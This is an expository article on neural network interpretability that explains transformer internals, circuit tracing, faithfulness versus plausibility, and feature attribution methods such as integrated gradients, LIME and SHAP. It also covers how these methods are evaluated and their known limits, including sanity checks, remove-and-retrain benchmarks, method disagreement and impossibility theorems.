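# Interpretability and Explanation Methods for Neural Networks: How They Work, How Reliable They Are, and Why Adoption Lags

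## What does it mean to explain a neural network?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. It might turn the pixels of a photograph into a probability for each of a thousand labels, or text into a probability for each possible next word. Programmers write the general form of the calculation, and training automatically sets the millions or billions of constants in it. The trained network often works well, but its developers usually cannot tell how it reached a given answer. Interpretability methods range from marking the pixels that affected a classification to tracing the intermediate steps behind a single word of a chatbot's reply.

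### How a network computes and learns

The basic element is an artificial neuron, or unit. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a constant (a *weight*), adds up the products together with one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

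Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the extra constant. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and b = 0, the sum is −2 and the result is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a negative weight as inhibition of the receiving unit by the sending unit's activity. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's results are the next layer's inputs. The nonlinear function is essential because without it any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. A layer's *activations* are the numbers the network computes there for a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

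Training begins with arbitrary weights. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then uses back-propagation, described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) and still the main method, to compute the *gradient*, which lists how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. No one decides during this process what a particular neuron should respond to. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an eight-layer image classifier trained this way on 1.3 million labelled photographs. The 70 passes through the photographs took about 12 days on one graphics card.

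### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. This vector starts off the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer changes the stream h in two steps:

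h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's stream. The *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers*, also called feed-forward layers, process each token separately, using the weighted sums and nonlinear functions described above. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions that researchers can examine component by component.

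### Why the weights do not explain the output

Someone with a neural network's weights can repeat every multiplication behind an output and still be unable to explain it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast the code that defines an image classifier with the classifier's trained weights. The code runs to fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it, but there are millions of weights, and nobody can read from them how the classifier tells a cat from a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

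Training can produce surprising strategies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small transformer that learned clock-style addition using a Fourier transform, a technique from signal analysis. Researchers understood the transformer's strategy only in retrospect.

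Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of the difficulty of explaining neural networks comes from the detail they absorb from the world. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short list of rules for Go, and a player who has mastered a handful still lacks most of what matters. Networks that recognise everyday objects seem closer to Go. Those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are hard to compress below roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot make sense of even the compressed versions. This is evidence against a short description of everything a network does, but weaker evidence against a short description of how it handled one input or one type of problem, which is the goal of much interpretability research. Any account short enough to follow must still leave out most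 of the calculation, so its worth depends on the question it answers.

### Four questions about one prompt

An explanation of a neural network may identify which parts of the input mattered, what information is present inside the network, what its internal parts are, or the steps by which it computed its output. A single prompt can show how much these explanations differ. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

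**Which inputs mattered.** Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", so the city name matters. *Feature attribution* methods make this kind of test systematic by scoring each *input feature* (here a word, elsewhere a pixel or a table column) by its contribution to one output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. But "Texas" does not occur in the Dallas prompt, so scores for input words cannot show whether the model used Texas to reach its answer.

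**What information is present.** A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To test directly for information about Texas, a researcher would run prompts about many cities through the model, save the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict each city's state from them. If the probe then predicted the right state for cities outside its training set, information about the state would be present at that layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that detecting information does not show how the network uses it. For example, in one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest response in an upper layer was to the lettering on a car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheels.

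Single neurons are often poor units for explaining a network, although they are the obvious choice. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Many researchers instead study *features*. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons. A likely reason that one neuron responds to such different things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To find features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model*, a more readable stand-in for the MLP layers, with 30 million features. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. On the Dallas prompt, they found groups of features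 that they named "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

**By what steps.** These parts formed a chain in the replacement model. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". There was also a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features. Researchers call a subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour a *circuit*. Because the replacement model may mislead, the team then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. In the most telling test, the team suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the model had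 only memorised the sentence, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The Dallas prompt is a chosen success, however, as the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

### Kinds of explanation

The Dallas analysis is a *post hoc explanation*, because Anthropic trained the model without trying to make it explainable. A model that is *interpretable by design* is instead built so that people can directly read the parts it uses to reach an output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting that label without checking it. Some researchers had regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation, for example, but later experiments cast doubt on that view.

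Explanations also differ in how many inputs they cover. The Dallas diagram explains one output, and the method behind it holds part of the model's calculation fixed for that one prompt. Other findings apply to many inputs. In the same model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. To give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A person contesting a refused loan needs an explanation of one output, while a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs needs something closer to an account of the whole model.

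Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. *Black-box methods* use only a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can query the model can apply them. *White-box methods* use its weights or activations, which outsiders often cannot obtain. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers differently, one from robust properties of the input and the other from a brittle shortcut. A black-box test exposes the shortcut only if the tester happens to try an input where the shortcut fails.

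### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how closely it matches what the network computes.

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got 95. Its written explanation described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Inside the model, the team found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was about 92, the other looked up that a final 6 and a final 9 give a final 5, and together they produced 95. They think the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add separately, through the adjustment of its weights. This evidence suggests that the written explanation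 is plausible but unfaithful. The internal account is also uncertain, because the team derived it from a replacement model that only approximates the original.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the stakes with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it encourages the judge to trust it without good reason.

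People's ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who could judge that by eye would already understand the model. Better decisions by users do not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's calculation. That leaves indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful a method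 is, for which models and on which inputs.

### A short history

Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) treated a concept as a pattern of activity across many neuron-like units, so that what a network learns about one concept carries over to others with similar patterns. Looking inside networks became more rewarding once deep image classifiers worked well. In a paper published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus projected activations back onto pixels. They found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. The pictures also revealed flaws in the early layers of a leading network of the time, and correcting them improved its accuracy. Many researchers working on language turned to probes, especially between 2016 and 2019.

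According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers then broadened their focus from why a model made one decision to how it solves a general class of problems. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued in *Distill* that features connect to form circuits from which people can read algorithms. They tested their understanding of curve-detecting neurons by setting all the weights by hand, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2021. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The Dallas study followed in March 2025.

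## Which parts of the input led to this output?

The most direct form of feature attribution is to remove the input features one at a time and record how far the output falls, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. However, this can miss features that matter. Suppose a network computes max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, even though setting both to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Removal is also slow, because it requires running the network once for every input feature, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixels. Researchers have devised many alternatives, each of which depends on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent or how large a change to consider.

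### Gradients

Back-propagation can compute gradients for inputs as well as for weights, and so find how an output S depends on each input feature:

scoreᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, and plotting these gradients produces a *saliency map*. For a linear function such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are w₁ and w₂, which describe the function completely. Some versions multiply each gradient by its input value, much as analysts of linear models multiply each coefficient by the value it applies to.

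Neural networks are not linear, and their outputs often level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a one-input network:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The score correctly reflects that a small change in x would have no effect, but it is a poor explanation of why the output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues blame the same flatness for saliency maps that highlight irrelevant parts of photographs.

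Saliency maps also tend to look speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. The resulting maps look cleaner, but later tests found little evidence that they are more accurate.

### Integrated gradients

To get past the flat region, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a whole path instead of taking one at the end. The user picks a *baseline* x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

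IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as *completeness*.

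In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although one translation system needed up to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness makes the result easy to check, because a total that is far off means the program took too few steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms, which are properties they argue any attribution method should have. They turned to axioms because, when they tried to compare methods by experiment, they could not tell whether an odd result came from a bad attribution, a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement. Another is that two networks that give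 the same output for every input must get the same scores.

The original paper also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy a fuller list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again from four different sets of axioms. The new proofs repair the mathematics but don't settle whether a user should want those axioms.

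### What a baseline assumes

An integrated-gradients score always compares the input with a baseline. If the baseline in the example above were 1 instead of 0, the score for x = 2 would be 0, because the output is the same at 1 and at 2. Both scores are correct for their baselines, and only the user can decide which comparison matters.

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, which treats black as the absence of anything to see. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0, even if the network recognised an animal by its black markings. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but they prefer black because the maps may be cleaner. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and whose output is close to zero. The first condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of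 a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. Attributions computed with that picture as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no real word. They justify this by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach that needs no gradients. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), is a black-box method that works on any classifier. It has four steps:

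1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are "superpixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
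4. Fit a linear model g to the classifier's outputs, allowing only a small number of parts to have nonzero coefficients.

The fit minimises the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², and the coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME therefore approximates a complicated function with a simple one near a single input.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere, and nobody could have seen this from its accuracy alone.

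LIME's inventors acknowledge that it has weaknesses. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will match it. Superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no patch is responsible for the tone. LIME can also be slow. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes, against under 3 seconds for a simpler model on a laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting process has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. How far from the input LIME samples has large effects. In the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a linear fit to inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 would have a slope of 0, the same as the gradient.

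### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theory offers another way to divide up an output. If several players earn a payout together, the Shapley value gives each player a share according to what that player adds. In feature attribution, the players are input features and the payout is the output. Imagine the input features arriving one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

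φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of input features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with absent inputs set to 0. Whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, so the Shapley values, which average over both orders, are (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients follow the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where x₁ is always the smaller number. The output therefore depends on x₁ alone, and the scores are (1, 0). Both pairs add up to the output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat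 subjective. The integrated-gradients result reflects which input limited the output, while the Shapley result reflects that the output needed both.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a practical toolkit called SHAP. Most networks cannot run with part of their input missing, so SHAP defines f(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known values:

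f(S) = E[ f(z) | z matches x on S ]

The baseline is a population of examples instead of a single blank one. For a linear model with independent inputs, the score reduces to wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), so an applicant whose salary is exactly average gets a salary score of 0, however large the model's weight on salary is.

Lundberg and Lee show that LIME, relevance propagation and several other methods all explain an output as a sum of scores, one per input feature. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the output, absent features get 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

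The exact calculation is impractical for most networks, because 15 input features already have 32,768 subsets. *Kernel SHAP* estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that theory dictates:

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

In this formula, s is the number of input features present and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four input features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. LIME instead gives more weight to copies with fewer parts removed.

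Correlated input features cause problems whatever weighting is used. The usual shortcut is to fill in missing values as if the features were independent, which can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The network's output on such a case may be meaningless. But if the method respects the correlations, a feature that the network ignores can get a large score because it is correlated with one that the network uses. Sawant and Krejčí add that, on one dataset, classifiers of similar accuracy can produce quite different SHAP and LIME rankings. The explanations may still be correct, since equally accurate classifiers may rely on different features, but the disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to use the rankings to learn about the data.

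### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Near the end of the network, each detector has a coarse grid of activations showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM weights each detector by the average gradient of the class score over its grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, keeps only the positive values, and stretches the result over the image. This produces a blurry patch that covers a region rather than individual pixels.

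Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the input. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ back in proportion to what it received from each unit i:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

If a unit has relevance 3 and received contributions of 4 and 2, it sends back 2 and 1. Practical versions change the rule slightly to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

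Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and its close relative DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Their first network computes max(0, h), where h = max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂). The second replaces h with max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂). The outputs are always equal, but at the input (3, 1), with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. The difference in DeepLIFT's scores is a defect if the goal is to learn how outputs depend on inputs. But the two networks perform different steps, and a method that cannot distinguish them also cannot show that a model reached a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way.

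### Randomising the weights

By 2018 there were many attribution methods, and researchers often judged them by whether the maps they produced looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a different test. They reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after.

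Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because they produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that doesn't use a neural network. An edge detector can trace a bird's outline convincingly, so a map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned.

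Integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird in the test photograph remained visible in the map after many layers had been randomized, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. When signs were included, however, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The resemblance probably persisted because the method multiplies by the input, which makes the image appear in the map whatever the gradients are. This matters most for pictures with many zero pixels, such as handwritten digits on a black background.

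In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the training set. The networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence for its class. Integrated gradients also preserved the digit's shape, so an analyst could have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation.

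Failing this test is good evidence against using a method to study what a network learned. Passing is weaker evidence in a method's favor, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied the test to LRP and found that its maps kept the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. It proposed a variant that largely removed the shape. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image transformer built to give explanations patch by patch, and reported that the maps changed greatly once the weights were randomized.

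### Removing pixels and retraining

If a method ranks pixels correctly by importance, deleting the top-ranked ones should lower the classifier's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the classifier was never trained on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separated these causes with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. They tested 18 methods and variants on three datasets, which required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each.

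On ImageNet, the standard network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images but 0.5% when a random 90% of pixels were missing. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the standard network had not been trained on images with missing pixels, rather than because information was lost.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Removing the pixels they ranked highest hurt the retrained networks' performance less than removing pixels at random, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did not help, and it made the results for gradients and integrated gradients worse. Two related variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that uses their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, though they noticed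 that both variants tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the image.

That observation has since become a reason to doubt the benchmark. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a method deletes an object's outline, the missing pixels still show its shape. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the procedure on small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM did well. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, so they blurred their own method's maps, and its results rose to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports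 a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

A more basic limit is that the retrained network is not the one the scores were meant to explain. If an image contains the same information twice, the original network may have used one copy, and the retrained network can learn to use the other. A faithful explanation can therefore do poorly in ROAR, although a poor result does undercut any claim that the method has found the pixels that carry the information.

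### When methods give different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One participant described a refused loan where two explanations disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had pushed the decision towards refusal or away from it.

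Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They cared about which input features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared features score 0.6. They applied the measures to six attribution methods across four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. In 86% of responses to an online study of 24 data scientists, participants either settled conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to settle them.

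Attribution methods can disagree even when each one is working correctly. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, the scores (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are both correct calculations, but a person who asks why a model refused a loan has usually not said which calculation they want. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree more often. This may make explanations less confusing, but methods that agree are not necessarily faithful to the model, because methods that share an assumption can make the same error.

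### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can safely infer from a score. Their theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is both complete (as defined above) and linear. A method is linear if, when a function is a sum of separate functions of each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

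Suppose f is a function of one variable, x, and the input x = 2 gets a score of 1 relative to a baseline of 0. By completeness, f(2) − f(0) = 1, but the score reveals nothing else about f. The function could climb steadily from 0 to 1, in which case a larger x would raise the output. It could level off at x = 1, as in the earlier example. Or it could climb to 2 at x = 1 and then fall to 1 at x = 2, in which case a larger x would lower the output. All three functions give the same score, so the score alone is not enough to decide whether to raise or lower x.

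The theorem generalises this. Choose any input, any input feature and any two ways in which the output might respond when that input feature varies within a certain range. A user wants to tell from the score which of the two is true. For any decision rule based on the score alone:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity and sensitivity are the rates of correct decisions when one or the other response is true, each measured on the worst-case model in the class. Deciding by coin flip also gives rates that sum to 1. The proof works by choosing the function's behaviour near the input, then changing the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. This requires the baseline to give some weight to values outside the range in question. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain the changed functions, which ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size provide.

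A positive score therefore does not in general mean that raising an input feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect, although scores are commonly read this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival measure. That conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that the scores could not guarantee it.

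A worst-case theorem might reveal little about the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then varied one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether each method's scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because those networks were simple. On images, every method was near chance. However, the image test varied single pixels, and few people want to know what one pixel does, so it is weaker evidence about larger patches.

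*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attribution fails even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated input features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, and proves that this can work in cases where individual scores fail.

### Narrower questions that attribution can answer

The natural reply on behalf of attribution is that the theorem defeats a particular use of the scores, not the scores themselves. Each method measures something definite, as the two worked examples show when the baseline is zero:

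| Method | What the score measures | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall in output when only this input feature is set to the baseline | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output along a straight path from the baseline | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Shapley values | Average change when this input feature joins the others in random order | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

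Bilodeau and colleagues accept part of this reply. They prove that plain gradients reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and that SHAP and integrated gradients do not. They also note that most methods are accurate for linear models. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, a user might want to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the network's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives 92% after five queries. Ten pixels require many more because the queries have to search combinations of changes.

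Attribution can also help researchers form hypotheses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of drug molecules, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which failed to combine information about atoms with information about bonds. In a question classifier, the scores revealed that the name "Charles" was pushing the answer towards yes or no. In both cases, as with LIME and the newsgroup posts, the scores pointed to something the researchers could check by other means. In 2026, Barez and colleagues similarly recommended attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as a stand-alone account of what happens inside a network.

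### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights set how much an attention head takes from each token, but they can be an incomplete measure of how much each token mattered to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that in the recurrent networks of the time, a word could also influence the output through the network's memory, which attention weights leave out.

Two papers from 2019 defined the dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither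 can be *the* reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network fixed, although the network had learned all its parts together. As a fairer test, they trained a whole new network to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This was harder, and how far the weights could diverge varied between datasets. On some tasks, giving every word equal weight barely reduced accuracy, so those tasks couldn't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. They also gave the weights to a much simpler model that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the artificial ones did, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about the words.

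The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights need not be a unique or faithful account of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make them meaningless. Attention is harder to interpret in transformers because they have many heads in many layers, and after the early layers each token's residual stream already contains information from other tokens. A large weight on a word's position may therefore reflect information that earlier heads moved there, not the word itself. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that attention indicates where information may flow, but not what the information is or whether the prediction needed it.

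### Attribution for language models

Chatbots raise difficulties that image classifiers do not. Their output is a passage of text rather than a single label, their input can run to many thousands of tokens, and deleting one word often leaves a sentence that no longer makes sense.

Relevance propagation needed new rules to work well on transformers, because its original rules covered only activations multiplied by fixed weights, and attention multiplies activations by each other. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues added these rules in a method called AttnLRP. One rule splits relevance equally between two activations that are multiplied together. AttnLRP needs about one backward pass per explained token, and the same pass gives relevance scores for the units inside the model. Attribution between internal components has since become a central tool for tracing circuits.

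ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, scores whole sentences of the documents a user supplies, rather than single words. It deletes random sets of sentences, records how probable the model's original answer remains each time, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. This is LIME with sentences as the parts, and it usually needs only a few dozen queries. Because it deletes many sentences at once, it can also detect the influence of a fact that two sentences both state, which removing one sentence at a time would miss.

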